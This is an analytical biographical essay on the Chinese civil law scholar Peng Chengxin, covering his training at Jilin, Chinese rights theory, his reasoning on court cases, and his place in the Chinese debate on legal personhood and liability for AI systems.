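# Peng Chengxin: career, theory of rights, and the turn to AI and law

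## Education and academic posts

Peng Chengxin (彭诚信) is a Chinese scholar of civil law and a professor at the KoGuan School of Law of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, where he has also been vice-dean and dean. His fields are the principles of civil law, property law, and data and artificial intelligence.

Civil lawyers have a place in the debate on AI because many of its practical disputes arise between private parties. When a company trains a model on its customers' records, someone has to decide whether the customers had a right that the company infringed. When an autonomous system injures a passer-by, a court has to decide who must pay. Some writers would let the system itself own property and owe debts. Lawyers have old concepts for all these matters and must either apply or change them.

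Civil law here means the law of relations between private parties. It determines who counts as a person, who owns what, which contracts bind, and who is liable for harm. (The term can also refer to the whole continental European legal tradition.) A private right is a right that one private party holds against others. It may hold against everyone, like a landowner's right to keep people off the land, or only against a particular person, like a seller's right to demand the price from the buyer. Private autonomy is the principle that people shape their own legal relations by choice. Nobody has to sell a bicycle, but a person who agrees to sell one owes it to the buyer.

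A legal subject is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and bear duties. China's Civil Code (*中华人民共和国民法典*, National People's Congress, 2020) has chapters on natural persons (human beings), legal persons (such as companies) and unincorporated organisations. As the Code stands, an AI system fits none of these categories and belongs with the things that subjects own and use.

### Jilin, Oxford and the rights-based school

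Peng took three law degrees at Jilin University in Changchun, north-east China: an LLB in 1994, an LLM in 1998 and a doctorate in 2002. Peng then did postdoctoral research at Oxford in 2003–2004. *Peng Chengxin*, the KoGuan School of Law faculty page, lists these stages but describes the doctorate only as a "Ph.D of Law", with no field, thesis title or supervisor. The field was probably civil law, given Peng's later career, but this is uncertain because Jilin was also a national centre for jurisprudence, the general theory of what law is and what it is for.

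Much of that reputation goes back to a conference in June 1988, when Jilin's law department and several other bodies brought legal scholars to Changchun to discuss the basic categories of their subject. Huang Tao (2018) writes in *走向個體化的權利時代* ("Towards an age of individualised rights") that a group of young and middle-aged scholars, backed by older colleagues, called there for law to become "the study of rights". They wanted to rebuild legal theory on two basic categories, rights and duties, with rights taking priority. Their position became known as 权利本位论, the rights-based theory. Its three main founders, Zhang Wenxian, Zheng Chengliang and Xu Xianming, all came from Jilin.

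The scholars at Changchun rejected the doctrine that law expresses the will of the ruling class and serves it in the class struggle. Under that doctrine, the word "right" had been suspect for decades. In 1958 Zhang Chunqiao published an attack on "bourgeois right", which the *People's Daily* reprinted with approval. Zhang praised the supply system of the revolutionary army, in which soldiers received their keep but no wages, and condemned graded pay and material incentives as a return to hierarchy. Campaigns against bourgeois right began that year and resumed around 1975. Huang points out that the principles under attack, especially the idea that people work harder when they have a stake in the result, became ordinary economic policy after the reforms began in 1978.

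Legal theory changed more slowly than the economy. In 1981 Zhang Guangbo, also of Jilin, published an article on the limits of legal rights, and Zhang Wenxian later credited him with first placing rights and duties at the core of law. Yet in that article Zhang Guangbo defined a right as a lawful means of realising the interests of the ruling class. Zhang Wenxian's own views were still changing in 1988, when he kept the ruling-class definition in one article and declared in another that law should be the study of rights. The idea also had sources outside Changchun. Young teachers from the Southwest College of Political Science and Law had presented a paper on the nature of rights at a conference in Suzhou in October 1986.

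Zheng Chengliang first set out the theory systematically in 1989, in an essay of just over five thousand characters. On this view, lawmakers may justify a new duty only on the ground that it will benefit the equal rights people already hold or have newly gained. Duties exist for the sake of rights, and a duty that protects no right binds no one. Zheng drew from this a commitment to equal rights, a free society, the variety of people's interests and their pursuit of worldly happiness. The last two had been suspect in earlier doctrine. Zheng held that the law should accept the pursuit of happiness whatever its motive, as long as it takes no unlawful form.

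The theory was more cautious than its slogans suggested. It dealt mainly with rights the law had already granted, and Zheng denied that it made the individual the only holder of rights. Groups and the public also had legitimate interests. Zhang Wenxian's definition, which the standard textbooks adopted, describes a right as a means, stated or implied in legal rules, by which a subject gains a benefit through relatively free action or inaction. A right therefore involves both a benefit and a choice, within limits set by the state.

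Critics responded quickly. Between 1988 and about 1991, Zhang Hengshan argued that duties come first, since a right has no compulsory force of its own and cannot take effect until someone else has a duty to respect it. He also accused the school of contradicting itself by praising rights as if they existed before any law while defining them as products of law. Orthodox Marxists objected that rights and duties form a unity and that under socialism the interests of individual, society and state basically coincide, so a theory that ranks rights above duties starts from a conflict that should not exist. Some of them dismissed the theory as an old Western doctrine unsuited to China.

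Huang concedes that the rights-based theory had logical gaps and attributes its success to the mood of the time, when people had begun to arrange their own lives and wanted a legal language for doing so. This explains the theory's popularity but does not answer Zhang Hengshan's objection. A better reply came in the early 1990s from scholars outside the original group. In 1991 Li Buyun distinguished between the rights people ought to have, the rights the law grants them, and the rights they enjoy in practice. With this distinction, it is consistent to say that some rights precede law and that legal rights depend on it. Xia Yong's 1992 book on the origins of human rights went further and treated human rights as moral rights that belong to people simply as people. Personality rights, which protect such things as a person's name, dignity and privacy, also entered Chinese legal discussion in the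 1990s.

Peng's time at Jilin fits closely with this history. If the first degree took the usual four years, it ran from 1990 to 1994, just as the argument was moving from legal to moral rights. In 2001, a year before Peng received the doctorate, Zhang Wenxian and Yu Ning first presented the rights-based theory as a distinct school of legal philosophy. A law student in Changchun in those years would very probably have met these ideas, and they may well have fed Peng's later interest in what a right is. But this link is inferred from place and date, and every civil lawyer works with rights, wherever they trained.

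### Posts in Shanghai

By 2020 Peng was a vice-dean at KoGuan, a professor and supervisor of doctoral students, and the head of the school's civil and commercial law discipline. These titles are listed in the author note to *论数据、信息与隐私的权利层次与体系建构* ("On the Right Levels and System Construction of Data, Information, and Privacy"; Peng and Yang, 2020), an article he wrote with Yang Siyi, a KoGuan master's graduate. The note also gives Peng's home as Jiaxiang, in Shandong province. A major grant from China's national fund for philosophy and social science supported the article as part of a project on personal data protection and the system of data rights.

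Peng later became dean of KoGuan School of Law. In a speech reported by the school, Gu Feng congratulated Peng on behalf of the university and praised the school's achievements under its earlier deans. Gu also described what the university expected next, including stronger interdisciplinary work, better teaching and stronger grass-roots Party organisation. KoGuan School of Law (2025) described Peng as dean in a May 2025 report on his lectures at Stanford Law School and the University of British Columbia's Allard School of Law. The Stanford lecture compared the European Union's rights-based model of data governance with the efficiency-driven American one, then presented a Chinese approach "between security and efficiency".

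The faculty page gives no dates for Peng's appointments. The years 2020 and 2025 are when he held the two offices, not necessarily when he took them up or moved to Shanghai.

The report of Gu's speech mentions Zheng Chengliang, Ji Weidong and Kong Xiangjun. Zheng and Ji also appear in Huang's history. Zheng wrote the 1989 essay on the rights-based theory, and Ji's 1991 article on legal procedure helped widen the debate from the rights people have to how they can defend them in court. The Shanghai school therefore had its own connection to the Chinese debate about rights before Peng led it, but this is not evidence that Zheng taught Peng or brought him there.

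### The civil law course

Peng has also led KoGuan's compulsory undergraduate course on the general part of civil law. The syllabus, KoGuan School of Law's *民法总论课程教学大纲*, divides the course into sixteen three-hour lectures, with half the marks for coursework and half for a final examination. It is undated but describes the General Provisions of Civil Law as "newly promulgated". China adopted that statute in 2017 and incorporated it into the Civil Code in 2020.

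The general part contains the rules that the rest of civil law shares. The syllabus describes this as extracting the common factor, a term from algebra. Sales, leases and wills all require a person with the capacity to act and a valid expression of their will, so the legislator states those requirements once, at the front. This shortens the statute but makes the first course rather abstract. Peng's course addresses this by starting from real, hard cases and drawing the general rules out of them.

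Students then learn to analyse a case by looking for the basis of each claim, which means working out who wants what from whom and which legal rule entitles them to it. In a hypothetical case, a fourteen-year-old spends 6,000 yuan of savings on a phone, and the parents want the money back.

1. The claim comes first. The child, with the parents acting on the child's behalf, wants 6,000 yuan from the shop.
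2. The student looks for a rule that leads to that result. Chinese law requires the parties to return what they received when a transaction has no effect.
3. The student checks whether the conditions of the rule hold. A child of eight or older can make a contract alone if it brings pure benefit or suits the child's age and understanding. For any other contract a parent must consent, before or afterwards. The hard point is whether a phone at that price suits a fourteen-year-old.
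4. Last come the shop's defences, for instance that the family waited too long to sue.

To answer, a student needs the lectures on natural persons, guardianship, the validity of legal acts and time limits. The method also guards against the common temptation to decide who deserves to win before looking for a rule.

Private autonomy is the course's declared starting point. In the example, the sale of the phone would normally bind both sides because both chose it. The rules on children are an exception for people whose choices are not yet considered fully reliable. Three of the sixteen lectures cover the legal act in general, the declaration of will, and the validity of legal acts. A fourth covers the conditions and time limits that parties can attach to these acts, and a fifth covers agency, in which one person makes a choice that binds another.

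The fourth, fifth and sixth lectures cover legal subjects: natural persons, guardianship, and legal persons and unincorporated organisations. The seventh covers the objects of rights, the things that subjects can have rights over. Students have to classify everything in a case as a subject or an object before they can ask what anyone owes.

Some of the syllabus reflects the Chinese university system more than Peng himself. The textbook belongs to a state series for teaching Marxist theory, and each lecture has an entry for its ideological content. In the lecture on the validity of legal acts, for example, students are asked to distinguish Marxist jurisprudence from that of the "exploiting classes", a phrase from the doctrine that the Changchun scholars had set out to replace. Chinese universities ask for such entries in all subjects, so the entries are poor evidence of a particular teacher's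 views.

One of the course's four aims is for students to master the core of rights theory, which the syllabus divides into the nature of rights, their classification and the remedies for their breach. Any course on the general part has to cover classification and remedies, but the nature of rights is a more philosophical topic, and a student could solve the case of the phone without considering it.

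## Rights theory and the main books

If no statute mentions the interest a person is suing over, the judge has to decide whether it amounts to a right, and the answer depends partly on what rights are for. Peng took the dispute between the two main theories, will theory and interest theory, as a starting point. China's national social science fund supported Peng's project "Research on modern rights theory", which was to begin by assessing both.

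### Two theories and two hard cases

Will theory holds that a right gives its holder power over another person's duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* explains this with two terms from the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld. A person has a claim when someone else owes them a duty. A power is the ability, under a set of rules, to change what people owe or may do. For a will theorist, every right includes a power over a claim. The owner of a laptop, for example, has a claim that others leave it alone, and has the power to release a friend from that duty by lending it to her.

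Interest theory holds that a right exists to further its holder's interests. The owner of a laptop, for example, has a right to it because owning it makes the owner better off. The power to lend the laptop is useful, but a right could exist without it.

Both theories have roots in nineteenth-century German private law, whose history Zhu Qingyu (2009) traces in *意志抑或利益* ("Will or interest"). Savigny and Windscheid described a right as an area governed by the individual's will. This suited private autonomy, since a person whose right is infringed may choose whether to sue. Rudolf von Jhering objected in 1865 that this view was backwards. He compared the holder of a right to a boatman, who decides how to steer, while the purpose of the voyage determines the destination. Jhering defined a right as a legally protected interest, which requires both a benefit and the law's protection of it.

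Jhering also saw that will theory has trouble with people who cannot form a will. Suppose a careless driver injures a six-month-old baby. The baby cannot sue the driver or waive compensation, so under will theory it seems to have no right against the driver. Interest theory avoids this problem because the baby has an interest in not being hurt.

A will theorist can answer that a guardian exercises the power for the baby. But the guardian must use it for the baby's benefit and may not forgive the driver on a whim, as an adult victim could, so the answer still relies on the baby's interests. Zhang Tu (2023) offers a different defence in *为权利意志论辩护* ("In defence of the will theory of rights"). Zhang argues that autonomy includes reflection on one's own aims as well as present choices, and that a child can hold a right without yet being able to exercise it. Zhang applies the same idea to rights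 that nobody can give up, arguing that rights are waivable by nature but that a moral agent still cannot waive the right not to be enslaved. The defence works better for a healthy baby than for an adult in a permanent coma, who will never be able to exercise a right.

Interest theory has its own hard case in contracts that benefit a third party. Suppose a grandmother pays a garage to repair her grandson's car, and the garage does nothing. Under Article 522 of China's Civil Code, the garage is liable to the grandmother. The grandson can claim for himself only if a statute or the contract allows it. Without such a provision, he has the stronger interest in the repair but no control over it. Will theory gives the right to the grandmother, who can insist on the work or call it off. Interest theory seems to give it to the grandson as well, simply because he would benefit.

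Interest theorists reply that a benefit alone does not give someone a right. For Joseph Raz, a person has a right only when their interest is a sufficient reason to put someone else under a duty, and a grandson's interest in a present may not be enough. Under Jhering's definition, the grandson has no right because the law does not protect his interest. Karl Larenz, a later German civil lawyer, thought this definition missed what was distinctive about rights, since criminal law can also protect an interest by punishing those who damage it. For Larenz, the distinctive feature of a right is that its holder may exercise it and dispose of it at will, which is close to will theory.

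Chen Jinghui raises a related objection in *權利的規範力* ("The normative force of rights"). A right carries more weight than the interest it protects, so the interest cannot fully explain the right. Raz's supporters explain the extra weight by appealing to the common good. A person's free speech, for example, also benefits everyone else. Chen answers that individual autonomy is central to any common good, so this appeal risks turning interest theory into will theory. The appeal also fails to explain why a duty is owed to one particular person, which any account of the garage case must do. In *共同善权利观的力度与限度* ("The strength and limits of the common-good view of rights"), Zhu Zhen (2018) adds that common goods conflict with one another, so how strictly the law protects a right depends on weighing them.

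Chinese scholars have also used the theories to analyse practical disputes. Liu Xiaoping (2019), in *为何选择"利益论"?* ("Why choose interest theory?"), compares two judgments on frozen embryos in the city of Yixing. Liu finds will theory behind the first court's reasoning, which was based on the purpose of having children, and interest theory behind the appeal judgment. Liu prefers interest theory because it is better suited to complicated relationships. Zhang Tu sees the same disagreement in the debate over whether China's Personal Information Protection Law protects people's control over their information or their interests in it.

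### Peng's account of a right

Peng's own view appears in *从法律原则到个案规范* (2014) ("From legal principles to norms for the individual case"), an article that came out of the funded project. In the acknowledgements, Peng thanks Zheng Chengliang, of Jilin's rights-based school, among other "teachers and friends". The article is mainly about how judges apply principles and explains only briefly, while discussing one case, what makes something a right. The account below is therefore a reconstruction, and a book-length treatment might well complicate it.

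In the case, which reached a Shanghai appeal court in 2010, a man had taken his father's ashes from a funeral parlour without the consent of his mother and sisters. They sued for the return of the ashes, so that they could bury them, and for compensation. The son said he had already scattered the ashes in a river. No statute clearly gave relatives a right to mourn at a grave, but the court found for the family on the ground of public order and good morals. Peng's argument for the result has four steps:

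1. The thing in dispute matters to the claimant. Either it has material or emotional value, or its loss would cause material or mental harm.
2. By the ordinary moral feelings of the place where the parties live, the law ought to protect people against that harm.
3. An interest that meets both conditions is a legal right. It matters little what the court calls it, or whether it has a name at all.
4. Protecting the right puts other people under a duty to respect it, and those who breach the duty are liable.

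Control plays no part in these steps, so the injured baby passes the test easily. Peng's second step departs from the simplest interest theory by also requiring a social justification for the interest. The result looks like Jhering's definition, except that Peng asks whether the law should protect the interest rather than whether it already does. This allows a court to recognise a right that no statute has named.

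It also makes the test rather wide. Many people would say that the grandson deserves his repaired car, and his disappointment is real. If so, he has a right under Peng's test even where Article 522 gives him no claim. Peng could answer that the test is for cases without a rule, but the Code supplies one here. This reply would defend the test as a method for judges, but not as a general definition of a right.

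Another mourning case in the article raises a problem for the fourth step. In Beijing in 2001, a man sued his elder brother for not telling him that their father had died. The court accepted that a child has a right to mourn a parent, but it rejected the claim, partly because the law named nobody with a corresponding duty and partly because the man had long neglected his father. On Peng's account, the court was inconsistent. If the man's interest in mourning deserved protection, other people had to respect it, and the court should have asked what that required of the brother.

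The appeal to ordinary moral feelings is the weakest part of the argument. In 2001 courts in Luzhou refused to enforce a will in which a married man left property to his lover, because they thought it offended good morals. Peng also starts from ordinary morality, but he asks whether the lover had exchanged sex for property and finds that the widow had not proved it. Two careful readings of the same moral code thus reach opposite conclusions. Dai Mengyong, who discussed a draft with Peng, also doubted that the ashes case lacked a rule, since judges could have used existing provisions on personal dignity, property or mental harm. Peng agreed that this would be better. But judges would still need principles to decide whether mourning fell under "dignity" or whether ashes were property, and the courts whose judgments Peng had collected did not use those provisions.

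Who can hold a right is a separate question from which interests deserve protection, and Peng and Li Dongyu address part of it in *人格权法自主知识创新的理论基础与制度表达* (2025) ("Theoretical basis and institutional expression of independent innovation in personality rights law"). They separate legal personhood, the status of being a legal subject, from personality rights, which they tie to the natural personality of human beings. On that view, the law could make something a legal subject without giving it the rights that protect human dignity, which bears on proposals to give AI systems rights.

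### A shop owner against the other owners

The main part of the 2014 article deals with conflicts between principles. A legal rule states conditions and a consequence. A principle, such as good faith, gives a reason for deciding one way but has no fixed conditions, and another principle may support the opposite decision. Peng borrows from the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy, who developed a theory of how to decide between conflicting principles.

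For Alexy, a conflict between a rule and a principle is really a conflict between principles. The rule is supported by a substantive principle and by the formal principle that people should follow rules made by a legitimate authority. A judge may set the rule aside only if the opposing principle outweighs both together. Peng doubts that anyone can add and compare these weights, since it is unclear whether respect for authority and, say, privacy can be measured on one scale. Alexy grades the importance of principles as light, moderate or serious and gives the grades numbers. Peng thinks this precision is impossible, though Alexy replies that the numbers only stand for judgments.

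Peng therefore keeps only one part of the theory, the law of competing principles. If principle P1 takes priority over P2 under conditions C, and P1 requires result R, then "if C, then R" is a valid rule. Alexy's example is a German case about a television documentary on the murder of four soldiers. One of the convicted men, who was about to leave prison, wanted to stop the broadcast. The Constitutional Court held that reporting on current crime normally takes priority over privacy. But this was a repeated report on a serious crime, it had no current news value, and it endangered the man's return to society. Under those four conditions privacy took priority, so they became the conditions of a new rule forbidding such broadcasts.

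Alexy finds the conditions by weighing. Peng looks for them in ordinary social life, or in what German jurists call the nature of things, and tries this on a dispute in Ningbo. Wu owned a shop unit in a large building. A property company had let part of the first three floors, including Wu's unit, to an electrical company. Owners making up 92 per cent had agreed and renewed the lease. Wu had not, and asked the court to end the occupation, restore the unit and award damages. In 2012 the appeal court rejected every request, citing good faith and fairness. Peng thinks the case was really about the abuse of rights, which Chinese civil law did not yet expressly prohibit, and reasons as follows:

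1. Two principles conflict. An owner may freely control property, but nobody may abuse a right.
2. Ownership normally has priority, because Wu did own the unit.
3. Four conditions reverse that priority. Wu had a legal right to rely on; the gain to Wu from enforcing it would be far smaller than the loss to the others; Wu had no proper purpose; and the restriction would not harm Wu's own interests, since Wu could share in the rent.
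4. The resulting rule forbids an owner to exercise a property right for a small gain, at much greater cost to others and without a proper purpose, provided that the owner does not lose by the restriction.

The second step is widely accepted. Yi Jun (2018), in *民法基本原则的意义脉络* ("The meaning and structure of the basic principles of civil law"), also holds that principles protecting the individual take priority over social ones unless stronger reasons outweigh them. The third step is more doubtful. The court noted that the units had no permanent walls between them and were of no use separately, and Peng adds that Wu had not shown any other proper purpose. But owners do not usually have to explain why they want their property back, and asking Wu to do so takes away much of the priority established in the second step.

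The fourth condition, the absence of harm to Wu, also changes its role. It is at first a reason for restricting the right, but in the final rule it limits how far the restriction may go. The second version is better, and an earlier judgment from Wuxi shows how it works. The court refused to evict a hotel from a 21.64-square-metre shop unit but upheld the owner's claim to rent. Wu and the Wuxi owner could both keep the income from their property but lost control of it. An interest theorist can regard that as a small loss, but for a will theorist it removes much of what made ownership a right. Peng's rule also counts the losses of all the other owners together, so each owner's position weakens as the building gets larger.

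Chen Jinghui had already warned in *原则、自由裁量与依法裁判* ("Principles, discretion and adjudication according to law", 2006) that principles leave judges too much discretion, and asked for further limits, including universality and proportionality. Peng answers that several judges normally decide a hard case together and will filter out one another's arbitrary choices. This helps against an eccentric judge but not against a prejudice the whole panel shares. Peng also describes the resulting rule as an expedient for the particular case, which is hard to reconcile with Chen's demand for universality.

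Article 132 of the Civil Code now forbids the abuse of rights, so courts no longer have to rely on good faith. They still need a way to recognise abuse, and Zhang Lanlan (2022) proposes proportionality as a guide in *比例原则的私法适用何以可能?* ("How can proportionality apply in private law?"). Applying it to Wu would add a useful question to Peng's list, namely whether Wu could have protected the same interest with less damage to the other owners.

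### Zhang Hengshan's alternative

Zhang Hengshan, who had argued, against the Jilin school, that duties come before rights, defines a right differently in *论权利之功能* ("On the function of rights", 2020), as the community's approval of conduct that harms no one. Most Western theories, he says, include only two people, one with a right and the other with a duty. Zhang adds a third party, the rest of society, who watch and judge. For example, people strolled along paths long before anyone spoke of rights. When the community calls strolling a right, it tells everyone that it accepts strolling as harmless, leaves the choice to the walker, objects to interference and will help if someone interferes.

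Zhang therefore rejects definitions based on interests. A factory may lose money by installing equipment to clean its waste water, yet the community accepts its conduct. Conversely, conduct that benefits the person doing it may be unacceptable because it hurts someone else. Peng says Wu had a right in the Ningbo dispute and abused it. Zhang holds that people must exercise their rights within harmless limits, so he would probably say Wu's right never extended that far.

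The definition does not easily cover the injured baby, whose right not to be hurt has little to do with anything the baby does. It also needs an account of harm. A new restaurant may ruin the one next door, yet its owner has a right to open it. To explain why this loss does not count as harm, Zhang would have to say which of the older restaurant's interests the law should protect. Peng tries to answer that question in the second step.

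## How Peng came to write on AI and law

On 20 July 2017 China's State Council issued its development plan for a new generation of artificial intelligence. One of its tasks was to clarify the "legal subject" of AI and the related rights, duties and liabilities. The Chinese wording could mean either deciding whether an AI system can itself be a legal subject or only deciding which people and companies are responsible for what the system does. Civil lawyers debated both questions over the next two years, and Peng joined them in 2019.

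Other events had drawn attention to the question. AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, had beaten the best human players of Go, and in October 2017 Saudi Arabia announced that it had granted citizenship to a talking robot called Sophia. Shi Guanbin (2019), in *人工智能民事主体资格论* ("On civil subject status for artificial intelligence"), describes a rapid increase in Chinese articles on AI and law from 2017. That year the Southwest University of Political Science and Law founded the country's first school of AI law. Some lawyers thought the enthusiasm premature, and Shi mentions a critic who called the research at the time "anti-intellectual".

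### Robots, companies and chimpanzees

Guo Shaofei (2018) went furthest, in *"电子人"法律主体论* ("The electronic person as a legal subject"). Guo defines an electronic person as a machine or software system, built with electronic technology, that has features of human intelligence and acts autonomously. A cash machine does not qualify, because it only follows steps people have fixed in advance. But Guo thinks even the AI of 2018 had enough autonomy to be more than an object under human control.

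Guo points out that lawmakers have changed the list of legal subjects before, and cites several recent official acts. In 2010 Paro, a robot seal that keeps elderly people company, was entered in a Japanese family register with its inventor as father. In 2016 the American road safety regulator told Google that the company's self-driving system could count as the "driver" under federal law. In February 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering an electronic personality for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. These precedents are rather weak evidence, because the American regulator was interpreting vehicle standards and the Parliament only listed personhood among the long-term options to study. Guo also cites the robot Sophia, but Shi notes that its developers had planned its apparently intelligent interviews.

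Guo's economic argument is better. Suppose a care robot notices that its patient is short of supplies and orders good but expensive ones. If the robot is legally an object, the patient bears all the consequences of the purchase and may stop trusting the machine. If it is an electronic person, a court can treat it as the patient's agent and apply the ordinary rules on agency, which protect people whose agents exceed their authority. But lawmakers could give the patient similar protection without changing the robot's status, for instance through a spending limit that binds sellers.

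Feng Jie (2019) came to the opposite conclusion in *人工智能体法律主体地位的法理反思* ("A jurisprudential reflection on the legal subject status of AI"). For Feng, a legal subject has to meet two conditions. It must have the capacity of will to hold rights and perform duties, meaning it can make choices and adjust its conduct by reflecting on its duties. Lawmakers must also have a good reason to grant it the status, and in the end that reason is always human benefit. Capacity alone is not enough, since slaves had it but slave-owning societies refused them the status.

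Companies meet both conditions. People run a company, the law attributes their decisions to it, and its separate assets protect investors and creditors. Chimpanzees, however clever, fail the first. In Feng's example, a chimpanzee that gets hit for stealing another's banana learns that stealing is punished, but not that it is wrong. Feng puts robots in the same category as chimpanzees. They learn which conduct leads to which outcome, but they have no concept of "ought" and, unlike companies, no human managers. Feng adds that an apology or a prison sentence would be pointless for a robot.

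Like will theory, this argument has trouble with babies. A newborn understands norms no better than a chimpanzee does, yet the law treats the newborn as a person. Shi makes a similar point against writers who think that personhood requires human intelligence, feeling and spirit. Feng could answer that babies belong to the species the law exists to serve, but then belonging to the species matters far more than having a will.

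Technology has also made it harder to defend Feng's factual claim that AI could identify similar cases but could not understand why judges should decide them alike. Current language models produce fluent explanations of that principle, so Feng would now have to show that they do so without understanding it.

Shi argues that lawmakers made companies into persons because this helped people to trade and invest, and that they may do the same for AI if people would benefit, whether or not AI has a mind. Yang Qingwang and Zhang Lei (2018) argue similarly in *论人工智能的拟制法律人格* ("On fictional legal personhood for artificial intelligence") that a fictional personhood, created by registration, is necessary to settle who owns what AI produces and who is liable for the harm it does. They would give priority to human rights.

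In Shi's scheme, a robot would be a limited legal person but still belong to its owner, who would hold whatever it earned and could spend it. Compulsory insurance, taken out before the robot left the factory, would provide its first assets for paying victims, and its earnings could be used if the insurance ran out. If insurers refused to cover the robot again after a claim, it would have to stop taking part in transactions. An owner who let it continue would be jointly liable for everything that followed.

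An owner could spend the earnings before any accident, so victims would depend mainly on the insurance. Shi also doubts that China needs such a scheme yet. Courts can treat a robot's poem as the work of the people who used it as a tool, and product liability and insurance can deal with self-driving cars. Wang Liming (2018), a civil lawyer at Renmin University, reaches much the same practical conclusion in *人工智能时代对民法学的新挑战* ("New challenges to civil law scholarship in the age of AI"). Wang thinks existing liability law is good enough for now, but lawmakers might reconsider if robots one day think as well as people do.

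### Peng and Chen's conditions

Peng entered the debate with Chen Jidong in *论人工智能体法律人格的考量要素* (2019) ("Factors to consider in the legal personhood of AI entities"), an article in the journal *当代法学*. Shi summarises it in one sentence and counts it with neither camp. By this account, Peng and Chen see flaws both in treating AI as a subject and in treating it as an object. Before making a robot a civil subject, they would consider:

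- whether it has capacity of will, in the sense that it can create new algorithms by itself or escape the constraints of its existing ones;
- whether it has property;
- whether legislators have chosen a system in which a subject comes into being by meeting set conditions, for instance through registration.

Shi describes the first two conditions as substantive and the third as formal, and implies that there may be others. The summary omits the reasons for them.

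The conditions on property and registration resemble those for a company, which has its own assets and comes into existence on registration. The resemblance helps answer Wang's question of where a robot's property would come from. Only a legal subject can own anything, so a robot cannot acquire property before it becomes one. A company's founders avoid this difficulty by committing capital that becomes the company's own once it exists, and a robot's maker or owner could do the same.

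Feng Jue is not persuaded by such comparisons. In *自動走行車による事故の責任分担時の財産基礎* ("The property basis for allocating liability in self-driving accidents"), Feng Jue opposes giving robots an "instrumental personality" backed by a pool of assets, and argues that those who want to create this fictional person must show that it achieves something a simple fund could not.

Capacity of will is the condition that separates a robot from a company, which relies on its managers' will. Sun Zhanli (2018) similarly requires a robot to have autonomous consciousness and the ability to express its will in *智能机器人法律人格问题论析* ("An analysis of the legal personhood of intelligent robots"), though it might hold particular rights, such as copyright, before then. Peng and Chen's test, as Shi reports it, at least concerns something an engineer could look for.

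The test would still be difficult to apply. A system that learns from data changes its behaviour in ways that nobody wrote down, so even a spam filter might pass on a loose reading, but nothing passes on a strict one, because even the most original output comes from a learning method that people designed. The test also favours machines that can escape their constraints, which people would find hardest to control. Anyone who wants personhood to serve human interests should hesitate to let such a machine own property. A defender of the test could reply that passing only makes a system eligible, and that legislators can still refuse to let it register.

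### A surgeon with no fault and no defect

John Frank Weaver, a lawyer in New Hampshire, proposed AI personhood for the more practical reason that some accidents leave a victim with nobody to sue. Two Chinese translations of Weaver's book came out in 2018. One kept the title's claim that robots are people too, and the other, from Shanghai People's Publishing House, changed it to a question, "Are robots people?" Weaver (2019) sets out the proposal in *人工智能机器人的法律责任* ("The legal liability of AI robots"), a translated extract from the book.

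In one of Weaver's cases, an AI surgeon is removing a gallbladder when a fragile artery bursts. No examination before the operation could have revealed the weakness. The machine repairs the artery but stops the operation because the patient has lost a lot of blood. The human doctor supervising it agrees with both decisions. The patient spends two extra weeks in hospital and needs a second operation. Investigators later find that the doctor supervised properly and that the machine worked as intended, with no defect or earlier damage.

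The patient cannot win a negligence claim, because nobody was careless, or a product liability claim, because the product had no defect. A contract claim would probably fail too, since hospitals promise a working machine, not a particular outcome. Chinese law would probably leave the patient in the same position, because Article 1218 of the Civil Code makes a hospital liable for injuries during treatment only if the hospital or its staff were at fault.

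Weaver prefers to treat the AI itself as liable. In Weaver's view, making the owner pay, as the owner of a dog might, would charge someone who did nothing wrong and put buyers off. Making the manufacturer pay would be like charging the maker of a wrecking ball for the buildings it knocks down, and would discourage new products. The AI's money would come from either compulsory insurance or a reserve fund. Under compulsory insurance, each machine has its own cover, which limits what its victims can recover. Under a reserve fund, a charge on every sale goes into a common pool for the whole industry. Owners and makers provide the money either way, but they know the cost in advance and owe nothing more after an accident.

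The patient would only have to prove an injury and show that the AI caused it. In return, the patient would accept less than a court might award, as injured workers do under workers' compensation. The lighter burden of proof could be a real advantage, because evidence can be hard to find, as Roland Mracek's case shows. During his prostate operation in Pennsylvania in 2005, a da Vinci surgical robot displayed error messages and stopped working, and the surgeons finished without it. Mracek later sued over continuing injuries but could not prove that the robot had a defect or had caused them. The court required an expert who understood the machine, and rejected a doctor who had performed many robotic operations. The manufacturer had no real competitor whose engineers could have testified instead. Human surgeons controlled the robot throughout, so the case did not test the liability of an autonomous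 machine.

Weaver's scheme does not fit the artery case very well. If a human surgeon had made the same good decisions, the patient would have received nothing, and Weaver does not explain why a machine's patient should be compensated. The AI may not even have caused the injury. The artery burst because it was fragile, and the machine probably saved the patient's life. An insurer could refuse to pay on that ground. Weaver could drop the requirement that the AI caused the injury and cover every serious complication of robotic surgery, but that would be insurance against bad luck, with little connection to the machine's liability.

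Feng Jie objects to such schemes more generally, because neither insurance nor a fund requires the robot to be a person. Drivers already buy compulsory insurance although the car is not a legal subject, and a compensation fund can itself be a legal person. Personhood would help to cap what owners and makers pay, but legislators can do that by statute. Feng also doubts that a cap would always be fair. If a pet owner set aside a small sum as the dog's "own" property and told someone the dog had bitten to claim only from that sum, most people would call it an evasion.

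Under Peng and Chen's conditions, unlike Weaver's, the AI surgeon would not be a person. It chooses between known treatments, and nothing in the case suggests that it can write new algorithms or act outside its existing ones. It also has no property, and Chinese law offers no way to register it as a subject. Weaver starts with a victim whom nobody has to compensate and uses personhood and insurance to provide the compensation. Peng and Chen start with the machine's characteristics and whether it already has assets. Their conditions don't cover who should pay this patient, so the patient would bear the loss unless legislators created a separate scheme.

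### Data, and the law in 2026

The AI surgeon would also have learned from the records of earlier patients, and lawyers have to decide what those patients, the hospital and the developer may each do with those records. Wang treated this as part of the same civil law agenda as robot personhood. AI companies process data from individuals, businesses and public bodies into new data, to which several parties may have a claim. Wang thought that data did not fit the division in China's property law between movable and immovable things. The General Provisions of 2017 mentioned the protection of data but left the details to other laws. Wang also described a case in which criminals used AI to crack website verification codes within milliseconds and steal personal information.

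Peng took up these questions in a 2020 article with Yang Siyi on the levels of rights in data, information and privacy. A hospital record shows why a lawyer might separate the three. The patient may want to keep a diagnosis secret, which is a matter of privacy. The name and address in the record are personal information because they identify the patient, even if the neighbours know both. The hospital's database of a million records is data, with a commercial value that no single record has. A patient who agrees to treatment has not obviously agreed to the sale of the database. Data was also the subject of Peng's Stanford lecture in 2025.

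It is not clear whether Peng's view of AI personhood has changed since 2019. The 2025 article with Li Dongyu distinguishes legal personhood from personality rights. That distinction is compatible with the earlier conditions, but someone who rejected robot personhood altogether could also accept it.

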